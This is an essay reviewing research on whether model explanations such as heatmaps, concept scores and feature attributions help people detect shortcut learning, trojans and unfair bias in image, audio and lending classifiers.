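The user study covered only the dog-breed classifier. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

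| | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the spurious model, and that among warned participants, only those with concept scores rejected it. That is a fair reading if the goal is rejection, but the explanations did have some effect on unwarned participants. Those who saw only predictions rated both models 4 out of 5, while those with heatmaps or concept scores gave the normal model a 4 and the spurious one a 3. A rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from deploying the spurious model.

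A one-point difference in ratings is weak evidence. The warned participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious model higher than the normal one for no good reason. A rating also doesn't show whether the person spotted the spurious signal or disliked something else about the model.

### A classifier in place of the human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than these results suggest. They first objected that heatmaps, concept scores and rankings each need a different similarity measure, so results can't be compared across types of explanation. They added that the scores can be badly misleading. In a toy task, they constructed ideal heatmaps, which marked a planted stripe whenever the model used it, and these scored 1.000 on detection of a known signal.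 Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. Using explanations from 70 models of each kind, they trained the second classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of model it came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The divergence score is the share of test explanations it classifies correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5 for any type of explanation.

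The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as it could possibly be, its average loss in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D(explanations from normal models, explanations from spurious models)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, which is why Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy.

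The image models had to recognise shapes in two sets of computer-generated pictures, and the planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On the simpler pictures, the second classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time with heatmaps, 80 to 89% with influential training images and 71 to 74% with concepts. On the other set, of three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98.7% of the time with heatmaps but only 57 to 87% with the other two types of explanation. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues had found inadequate.

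For the three-dimensional shapes, the second classifier identified the kind of model at least 98% of the time, even from heatmaps of pictures that had no planted signal and belonged to a class that never had one in training. This is the most surprising result, because nothing in those heatmaps should indicate the kind of model. Cardozo and colleagues saw no sign in them that a person could use, and they conclude that much of the information is imperceptible to human readers.

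The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people notice a shortcut, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanation contains any trace of one. The second classifier also had a large advantage over the engineer. It was trained on labelled explanations from 140 models and tested on the same signal. The signal was "unknown" only in the sense that its training didn't specify where in the picture the signal was. An auditor with one suspicious model and no labelled collection of similar ones could not build such a classifier. Software might still be able to learn to recognise shortcuts in general from explanations, but training a separate classifier for each signal doesn't test that.

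### Reading thousands of explanations at once

If only one X-ray in fifty has a tag, a reader who inspects ten heatmaps will probably see only sensible ones. Older methods address this by collecting explanations for a whole dataset and searching them for patterns.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). They found a classifier that recognised photographs of horses by a copyright tag in the corner. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

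Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how SpRAy works. It computes a heatmap h for every image and measures how similar each pair is, for example with

s = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

It links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours and uses this network to place all the heatmaps on a map with few dimensions, where similar ones lie close together. A person then inspects the clusters. In one example, half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits were red and all the remaining digits were white. The heatmaps of the zeros formed two clusters, and the model relied on colour in one and shape in the other.

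SpRAy can also use scores from layers deep inside the network instead of heatmaps over pixels. This partly addresses heatmaps' difficulty with features that have no location, such as an overall colour cast. But people can't read these scores directly, so they have to work out what a cluster has in common by looking at its images.

Clustering groups similar explanations but doesn't identify which groups are suspicious. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced OSCAR, a method for testing a specific suspicion, such as that a chest X-ray model is using the patient's sex. OSCAR compares the audited model with one that learned the same task from balanced data and another that learned to predict the patient's sex. It divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by importance for each model, and takes each region's median rank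 over the dataset. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's more than the task alone would explain.

To measure this, OSCAR uses a partial correlation. It first removes from the rankings of the audited model and the sex predictor whatever the balanced model's ranking can account for, then correlates what remains:

ρ = corr(e_audited, e_sex)

Here each e is the residual from a linear regression of a model's ranking on the balanced model's ranking. Mapping each region's contribution to ρ shows where the shortcut probably lies.

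Achara and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays by training a model to detect fluid around the lungs. Of its 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with fluid and 4,975 showed men without it. Only 25 showed women without fluid, and 25 showed men with it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the images. It was 0.85 to 0.97 for a model trained to recognise hair colour from similarly skewed photographs of faces, and 0.89 for brain scans. As they added more images of the rare combinations to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

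They also ran a check that distinguishes a model that uses a feature from one that merely encodes it. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the internal state of the skewed X-ray model with a score of 0.924, where 0.5 is guessing. The balanced model's score was almost as high, at 0.909, although that model did much better on its worst group of patients. An auditor who took the presence of this information as proof of a shortcut would have flagged both models.

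OSCAR still requires the auditor to name the suspected attribute, label the images with it and assemble enough balanced data to train another model. An auditor who has all this can also compare the audited model's accuracy across the groups, and a large gap would reveal most of the problem without any explanation. The heatmaps add the location, which matters when a radiologist must judge whether the model is responding to disease or to the patient's anatomy.

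Averaging over a dataset can also hide a shortcut that occurs in only some of the images. In a follow-up study, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore computed separate maps for each image and sorted the images into eight overlapping groups with similar maps. On the chest X-rays, the regions linked to the shortcut lay around the shadow of the breast and below the lungs, while those linked to the task lay in the lungs. The model got nine of the ten face photographs that best matched one group wrong. Of the ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, and blond men were rare in the training data.

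The groups also helped decide which images to check first. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used these rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained substantially more than 20% of the errors across five datasets and two kinds of network. This could save an auditor time, but only after someone has correctly labeled a reasonably large sample.

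We can be less certain that the shortcut maps mark what the models used. In nearly every case, accuracy fell further when the researchers covered the regions linked to the task than when they covered random regions. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut should have narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups of images, but it narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others. Covering part of an image also makes it unlike the training data, which can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

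The method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) finds the training images that most influenced a prediction and highlights the part of each that mattered. If a training photograph shows a person and a dog, the method highlights the person when the model is classifying another person and the dog when it is classifying another dog. This could spare readers from having to guess what the influential images have in common, as they must with ordinary rankings of training images. Bacha and George report that the method exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional heatmaps missed.

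### Shortcuts in sound

An audio clip is even harder to audit by eye, because a curve showing which moments mattered doesn't show what could be heard in them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, describe the important moments in words. They silence different combinations of 100-millisecond segments, record how the classifier's output changes, and keep the 10% of the clip that mattered most. Six audio-language models describe what remains. Another language model then condenses the descriptions from 30 clips into five recurring concepts for each class, and the researchers keep a concept if it came from at least three of the six audio models.

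To test the method, Bolaños and colleagues trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with another one: applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech, liquids with female speech, and dogs with clocks. They did not assume that the classifiers had learned these shortcuts. They checked by testing each classifier on clips with and without the accompanying sound:

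| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

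Recall here is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips. It fell significantly for every pair except dogs and clocks, so four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method clearly identified three of those four shortcuts. For the bird classifier it produced only "continuous sound", which might prompt an auditor to go back and listen. It didn't report that the dog classifier relied on clocks, and none of the three shortcuts it identified appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained on clean clips.

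A list of words is much quicker to read than thousands of curves, and nobody had to suspect laughter in advance. But the list contains mistakes. For the applause classifier trained on clean clips, the concepts included "explosion" and "beep". Bolaños and colleagues think the audio models mistook dense clapping for an explosion and abruptly cut music for a beep. They knew which sounds they had planted, but an auditor who didn't might waste time looking for explosions in the training data.

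### Trying to find and remove shortcuts from scratch

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, published in April 2026, tested both finding a shortcut and removing it, under conditions closer to those of a hospital with little data. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the "symmetric" version, 98% of the images in one class had the shortcut feature and 98% of those in the other class lacked it, so each of the two rare combinations of class and feature had eight training images and two validation images. In the "asymmetric" version, only one combination was rare.

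Ordinary validation gave almost no sign of a problem. One classifier had to judge whether a small square was bright or dark, but could use the brightness of the background instead. It scored 97.5% on validation images with the same skew as the training images, but only 51.1% on a balanced test set and 1.8% on its worst group. A classifier for breast-cancer tissue that could rely on the colour cast of each hospital's slides scored 99.0% in validation and 55.3% on a balanced test set.

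Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to identify which images had the shortcut feature. It worked nearly perfectly for the squares. In a set of face photographs where a watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces, SpRAy put 30 images in the rare group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. It produced no usable groups for a hair colour classifier that relied on gender. The results probably suffered because there were so few examples of the rare combinations and because the watermark appeared in every photograph and varied only in strength.

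Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings and looking at many maps. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced their results. The maps contained many patterns, and it took prior knowledge to recognise the important one. This is the difficulty that Adebayo and colleagues had identified, now at the level of a dataset.

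SpRAy sometimes found something other than the planted shortcut. Tissue slides with a black bar across them formed a conspicuous cluster, while the colour cast went unnoticed. In the hair-colour task, SpRAy grouped the faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because they were looking for the planted shortcut. A real auditor might have considered them discoveries, since the black bar appeared in only one class in the training sample and so could also have served as a shortcut.

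They compared five repair methods. DFR and Group DRO don't use explanations. DFR retrains the last layer of the network on a small balanced sample, and Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group the model is doing worst on. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use concept explanations to identify the direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for responding to it. All four methods require knowing which images have the shortcut feature.

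The remaining method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), doesn't need those labels. It alters each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction and shows the result to a teacher. Suppose the classifier switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" when only the watermark becomes bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so CFKD adds the altered photograph to the training set with its original label.

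The table gives the average accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut, in per cent, when the methods that need labels had correct ones:

| | Before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
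| Cancer tissue, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Cancer tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the highest average in six of Delzer and Bender's nine comparisons, and a method based on explanations came first in eight. The exception was the asymmetric version of the cancer task, where CFKD brought no improvement on average and slightly worsened the result for the worst group. The comparison was also a little unfair to DFR, which works best with fresh data but here had to reuse images the model had already memorised.

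The advantage shrinks when nobody knows which images contain the shortcut. With labels from SpRAy instead of correct ones, RR-ClArC's score fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the smiling faces and from 79.8% to 68.8% on the follicles. The follicle score was lower than before the repair. Follicles are the most realistic of these cases because the shortcut (larger follicles tend to be more mature) was already in the data.

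CFKD avoids this problem by relying on the teacher, which in these experiments was another model, trained on data without the shortcut. Delzer and Bender assume that a human expert could do the same job. That is plausible for smiles but less obvious for tissue slides, and experiments in which clinicians work with biased models give reason for caution. Still, the teacher's task is easier than the one the unwarned participants failed in 2022. They had to work out from an explanation what the model was doing wrong, while the teacher only has to look at an altered picture and say what it shows.

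### Shifted data and hidden triggers

An auditor can sometimes discover a shortcut without any explanation by testing the model on data from a different source. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used both this kind of test and explanations to audit models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different sources, so the models could use any difference between the sources to predict the diagnosis. They performed well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals. The drop revealed a problem, and explanations helped identify it, because heatmaps often highlighted text and other markers outside the lungs.

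DeGrave and colleagues also warned against relying on outside data alone. A new hospital may have the same markers or habits as the old one, in which case a model that uses them will pass the test but fail later at another hospital. Explanations can reveal such a shortcut even while accuracy looks good. Heatmaps succeeded in this audit, but the people reading them were researchers who had strong reasons to suspect the data and knew what X-rays normally look like, so the audit doesn't show that a hospital's IT department would have noticed the markers.

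Bacha and George cite earlier work which found that some heatmap methods produce similar maps even after researchers scramble the model's parameters. A heatmap that still looks reassuring when the data change may therefore reflect the outlines in the image more than anything the model has learned.

Some brittleness doesn't show up in the available data. A language model's answer can change because of an irrelevant edit that nobody thought to try. Someone may also have planted a trojan, which makes a model behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular sticker in the corner of a photograph, and then give the wrong answer that the attacker chose. If no image in the auditor's collection contains the sticker, heatmaps of those images can't reveal the trigger, even if the auditor clusters a million of them.

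Casper and colleagues tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, using three kinds of trigger: small patches, changes to the style of the whole image, and ordinary objects. They then tried 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger, an advantage no real auditor would have. The methods still often failed to highlight the trigger.

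The study also tested seven methods that need no images containing the trigger. These generate pictures, or small patches to paste into pictures, that push the model towards a chosen answer, in the hope that the results will resemble the trigger. Participants looked at the generated pictures and tried to pick the trigger from a list of options. These methods are closer to what an auditor needs because they can reveal features that are missing from the dataset. However, the test was easier than a real audit, since participants knew that there was a trigger and that it was on the list.

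## Judging from explanations whether a model is unfair

A single X-ray can be enough to reveal a shortcut such as a hospital tag, but unfair treatment of a group may not show in any one decision, because it can consist entirely of a difference in rates between groups. Suppose a lender's model checks whether applicants have worked for the past five years without a break, and 70% of the men and 30% of the women applying have done so. The model approves 80% of people with an unbroken record and 40% of the rest, and it never receives anyone's gender.

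| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with an unbroken record | 70% × 80% = 56% | 30% × 80% = 24% |
| Approved without one | 30% × 40% = 12% | 70% × 40% = 28% |
| Approved in total | 68% | 52% |

This model fails demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate in every group:

P(approved | woman) = P(approved | man)

A woman whom the model refuses might learn that the break in her employment counted against her. That explanation is faithful, and a man with the same break would get the same one. Changing the gender on her application and resubmitting it would make no difference either. The 16-point gap is the product of two differences:

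68% − 52% = (70% − 30%) × (80% − 40%)

An explanation can reveal how much the model's output depends on the employment record. But the difference in how often men and women have unbroken records is a fact about the applicants, and nobody could find it by inspecting the model. If men and women were equally likely to have unbroken records, the same model with the same explanations would satisfy demographic parity.

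People can disagree about whether the gap is unfair. The lender might say that people with unbroken records repay more reliably, and a critic might answer that women take more breaks because they do more of the childcare. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that demographic parity is only one of more than fifty proposed measures of fairness, many of which conflict.

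### Four ways to explain a prediction about reoffending

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers in the United States to judge the fairness of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The software was a simple model that the researchers trained on records from Broward County, Florida, using race as one of its five features. The records came from the dataset behind an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that journalists had accused of overestimating the risk posed by African American defendants.

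Each participant saw one style of explanation. For Iliana, a young African American defendant whom the model expected to reoffend, the four styles looked like this:

- **Influence:** a list of all the features, with plus and minus signs for their weights. Being African American had one plus, and being under 30 had four.
- **Demographic:** the reoffending rate for each category in the training data, such as 55% for African American defendants and 40% for Caucasian ones.
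- **Sensitivity:** the changes that would have reversed the prediction. One was that Iliana would have had to be Caucasian.
- **Case:** the number of identical people in the training data (10) and how many of them reoffended (6).

The researchers tested for two kinds of unfairness. For unfairness in a whole model, they compared a model trained on the raw data with one trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment moved the weight for being African American from 0.177 to −0.036. For unfairness to individuals, they looked for defendants whose prediction would flip if only their race changed. With the raw data they found 23, all borderline cases. Each participant rated the fairness of six defendants' predictions from 1 to 7, including two that would flip with race.

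On average, participants rated the adjusted model as fairer and the race-dependent predictions as less fair. Sensitivity and case explanations, which concern one defendant, helped participants distinguish the race-dependent predictions from the others more than influence and demographic explanations did, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The effect of sensitivity explanations became clear once the researchers accounted for participants' views on using race to predict crime. About a third of participants (33.1%) considered this fair or neutral, and they did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one, so an explanation can show such people exactly what a model does without changing their judgment of its fairness.

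Dodge and colleagues call these views "prior positions", but measured them after the rating task, so the explanations could have influenced them. Low ratings also had causes other than race. Case explanations tended to get the lowest ratings, and one participant objected that a defendant "was compared to only 22 other identical individuals". Every group saw explanations, so the experiment compares styles but can't show whether any of them was better than no explanation. The sensitivity explanations also made the task easy by stating outright that race had decided the outcome, which they could not have done for a model that used a proxy for race.

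### Gender on the form, or a women's college

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared direct bias, in which the model uses the protected feature itself, with bias through a proxy. The researchers took real loans from the lending website Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw a university instead, sometimes a women's college. Simple models trained on these data learned to rate women or applicants from women's colleges lower.

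The 350 participants, all in the United States, saw the AI's prediction for each applicant and predicted whether the applicant would repay on time. About 60% of them also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how far each feature had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". In the first round, everyone judged five men and five women. The AI predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, so the women's approval rate was 0.67 times the men's. Fairness was first mentioned after the round, when participants rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that the AI was fair across genders.

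Before a second round of ten applicants, all participants learned that the AI had failed the 80% rule. Under this US anti-discrimination guideline, an approval rate for one group below 80% of another's is evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender would also fail, at 76%. Some of the participants who saw universities also received a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. The rest learned only that models can use proxies, such as postcode for race.

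The table shows how much each intervention changed the average results. The parity ratio is each participant's approval rate for women divided by their approval rate for men. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Fairness rating | Women approved (points) | Men approved (points) | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adding explanations, first round** | | | | |
| Gender shown | −0.89* | −13* | −4 | −0.13* |
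| University shown | +0.11 | −7* | 0 | −0.10* |
| **Disclosure, without explanations** | | | | |
| Gender shown, bias disclosed | −0.29 | +6 | 0 | +0.09 |
| University shown, bias disclosed | −0.21 | +3 | +1 | +0.04 |
| University shown, bias and link to gender disclosed | −0.42* | +8 | +1 | +0.06 |
| **Disclosure, with explanations** | | | | |
| Gender shown, bias disclosed | −0.01 | +8* | +2 | +0.09 |
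| University shown, bias disclosed | −0.43* | +7* | 0 | +0.10* |
| University shown, bias and link to gender disclosed | −0.66* | +10* | −3 | +0.16* |

Explanations made people notice the direct bias. The fairness rating fell by almost a full point, and the share of people who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the AI rose by 33 percentage points. When the bias operated indirectly, through universities, neither measure changed significantly. In both cases, people who saw explanations agreed more with the AI's bias, approving fewer women and about as many men, so noticing that a model is unfair evidently does not ensure that people resist its advice.

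The participants' comments suggest why the proxy went unnoticed. Some people who saw explanations treated the model's bias as information about the college. "The applicant didn't go to a good college," one wrote about an applicant from a women's college. A participant who suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college did "not quite" know how to find discrimination in the charts. Among people who saw universities, explanations made the model seem more predictable, by 0.69 points on a five-point scale, but did not make it seem less fair. People who generally trusted AI more were less likely to recognise the proxy bias, but their trust made no significant difference to whether they recognised direct bias.

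Disclosure made people with explanations fairer, but mostly by undoing the harm the explanations had done. People who had both explanations and disclosure in the second round showed no significant improvement in parity over people who had neither in the first. The gains from disclosure are also uncertain. Every group received some disclosure between the rounds, so practice may account for part of the change. The survey may also have contributed, because asking about fairness across genders hints at possible gender bias.

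Accuracy rose by 4 points with explanations when participants saw gender and by 2 points when they saw universities. These gains offer limited reassurance because the researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment outcomes, so people who followed the biased model would tend to score better.

### How a chart's design changes what people notice

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested whether some charts reveal direct bias better than others. Their model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. In a test set, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The experiments had 818 participants in total, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and each participant looked at seven scenarios. One scenario showed, side by side, a man and a woman who were identical in every other respect, with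 one approved and the other refused.

In the first part of the study, 438 people saw one of six kinds of chart. LIME, ELI5 and two SHAP charts directly show how much each feature pushed the decision up or down. A ceteris-paribus plot draws a curve of how the output would change if one feature changed, and Anchors gives if-then rules. The average scores were:

| | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
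|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus plot | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People perceived the most bias with SHAP force plots and the least with ceteris-paribus plots, where trust was also highest. Comprehension differed partly because the test asked which features mattered and in which direction. LIME displays those answers, while readers of a ceteris-paribus plot have to infer them from the curves. When the researchers added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus plots, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, perceived bias rose by 0.22, and trust fell by 0.26.

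Two further experiments used a new chart that combined the most helpful elements. In one, the researchers replaced the biased model with one trained to satisfy demographic parity, and perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations. In the other, they kept the biased model and compared a simplified version of the chart with one that added ceteris-paribus plots. Perceived bias was 0.27 standard deviations lower with the added plots, although comprehension barely differed. Changing the chart therefore reduced perceived bias almost as much as removing a seventeenfold gap in approval rates did.

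People's judgements were much more strongly associated with self-interest than with either change. Participants perceived 0.98 standard deviations less bias when they thought the model would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one.

Every chart in the study included sex as a feature, so the results don't show whether people can detect bias when a model uses proxies for sex instead. One question used for the bias score was whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, and a participant could answer yes just from seeing the word "sex". Some participants did consider the fair model discriminatory only because its inputs included sex and age.

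### What a feature's importance says about fairness

That reaction is common in research too. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found seven recurring claims, including that explanations let people report unfairness, trace its sources and reduce it. Many of the articles were vague about the kind of fairness involved and who would benefit. One quoted article calls an algorithm fair if it does not explicitly use protected features, a standard that the invented lender meets.

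Deck and colleagues object that giving little importance to a protected feature is neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity. Other features can carry the same information, as the employment record does. And if the groups differ in ways that matter to the decision, the model may have to use the protected feature to approve them at equal rates. The invented lender could raise women's approval rate to 68% by approving 63% of women with a break in their record, while still approving 40% of men with one. Its model would then satisfy demographic parity, and a faithful explanation would list gender.

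Using a protected feature can also be the fairer choice. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests that predict success at college. Some applicants can afford training and a second attempt, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model can allow for this only if it uses group membership. An explanation can show that a model uses race or gender, but someone still has to judge whether that use is justified.

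An explanation can also leave out gender and still apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien (2025) show this in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, using abductive explanations, which list a minimal set of features that guarantees a decision whatever the applicant's other features are. In an example based on German credit data, a model rates a man called Yahya as a good risk. The explanation lists his age, savings, marital status (single), the duration of his last credit and the purpose of the loan (a car). The data contain no single women who wanted a loan for a car, so the explanation covers only men. A reader would need to know the data as well as the explanation to discover this.

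Sonna and Grastien also prove that wherever such a proxy exists, two models can make the same decision about every real applicant although one uses gender and the other does not. Someone comparing the models' explanations might call one biased and the other fair, even though no applicant would fare better with one than with the other.

They conclude that Yahya owes his rating mainly to his gender, but the example doesn't establish this, because women might get the same rating in another way. Their proposed audit addresses this by comparing men and women of equal "aptitude", but someone first has to decide which men and women count as equally creditworthy.

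Deck and colleagues note that the explanation tools LIME and SHAP do not account for correlations between input features. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) found that many prominent explanation tools lack features that could be critical in detecting bias. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, explanations produced after the fact, without access to the model's internals, cannot reliably certify a model as fair. An organisation under audit may also supply explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

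### Using explanations to locate the cause of a gap

Some researchers cited by Deck and colleagues argue that fairness audits don't need explanations. An auditor can find the invented lender's gap just by counting approvals by gender. But the count doesn't show what the lender should change, and explanations can help with that.

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) uses Shapley values to divide the demographic parity gap itself among the features. In a simple model where each feature adds a fixed amount to the chance of approval, this comes to

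gap = Σ (effect of feature i) × (share of men who have it − share of women who have it)

For the invented lender, the only term is 40% × 40%, or 16 points, so the employment record accounts for the whole gap. Suppose the model also used savings, which affected each applicant's chances more than the employment record did, and that equal shares of men and women had savings. An explanation of one decision might rank savings first, although they would contribute nothing to the gap. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) similarly calculates a value for each group and divides the difference among the features.

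Dividing the gap by feature ignores any influence that the features have on each other. For example, women's career breaks might also reduce their savings, so part of the gap would remain even if a lender dropped the employment record. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes a method that instead divides the gap among causal paths from the protected feature to the outcome. Another method looks for groups of training examples whose removal would reduce the unfairness most. Causal methods depend on assumptions about what causes what, and Deck and colleagues warn that these may not hold in practice.

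A simpler approach is to compare each feature's average attribution for men and women. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that this can miss a difference in the model's decisions or suggest one that doesn't exist, even if the comparison covers the whole distribution of attributions. For example, a lender gives one point for a steady job and one for owning a home, and approves anyone with two points. Half the men have both and half have neither, while half the women have only the job and half have only the home. Each feature contributes equally to men's and women's scores, but the lender approves half the men and none of the women. Conversely, differences in two features can cancel out and leave the approval rates equal.

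Laypeople can use group statistics, at least when the statistics are calculated for them. Verheyden and colleagues built a dashboard for a system that recommends job vacancies and tested it on 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The candidates were invented, and the researchers had planted biases involving age, gender and language fluency. The dashboard showed four fairness measures and an overall score for each group. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group.

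They did so without understanding the measures very well. The median score on a test of understanding was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and how well people thought they understood depended more on their prior familiarity with the subject than on their test results. People can find the group with the worst score mostly by reading the screen. But users choose how much weight each of the four measures gets in the overall score, so someone who misunderstands the measures could change which group appears worst off.

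## Correcting biased recommendations with the help of explanations

The participants in Verheyden and colleagues' study only had to name the disadvantaged group. Someone who reviews a biased model's recommendations has to decide, one case at a time, which of them to reject. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a corrective override, and rejecting a right one is a detrimental override. If there are only two possible answers, the reviewer's accuracy is

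accuracy = r(1 − F) + (1 − r)H

where r is the share of recommendations that are right, and H and F are again the shares of wrong and right ones that the reviewer rejects. Suppose an explanation makes reviewers suspicious of a model, so that H and F both rise by 10 percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time, accuracy falls by 8 points. If it is right half the time, accuracy doesn't change, so an experiment with an unusually bad model can hide the cost of indiscriminate overriding.

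### The same advice with different words highlighted

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, eight of which were right and six wrong. All six errors followed gender stereotypes. The AI labeled three women professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

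A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw LIME highlighting from one of two models, which made the same recommendations for all 14 biographies but based them on different words. One model used task-relevant words such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering".

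People who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI as less fair than people who saw task-relevant words highlighted (2.54 versus 3.53 out of 5) and overrode its recommendations more often. Average accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between people who saw gendered words (58.0%), task-relevant words (56.9%) and no explanations (59.5%). Accepting every recommendation would have resulted in 57.1% accuracy. Neither kind of highlighting improved the ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides.

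The participants who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who considered it fairest overrode 31%. Again, the ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides was the same at every level of perceived fairness. Participants rated fairness after the task, so some may have rated the AI as unfair because they had often disagreed with it.

The highlighting did change how the errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors and 21.9% of the men for teachers. Task-relevant highlighting widened this gap, while gendered highlighting halved it, from 19.3 to 9.7 points. With gendered highlighting, participants mistook fewer women professors for teachers, but more men. They had not become better at finding the AI's mistakes, though an employer who worries that women are missing out might still welcome the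 smaller gap.

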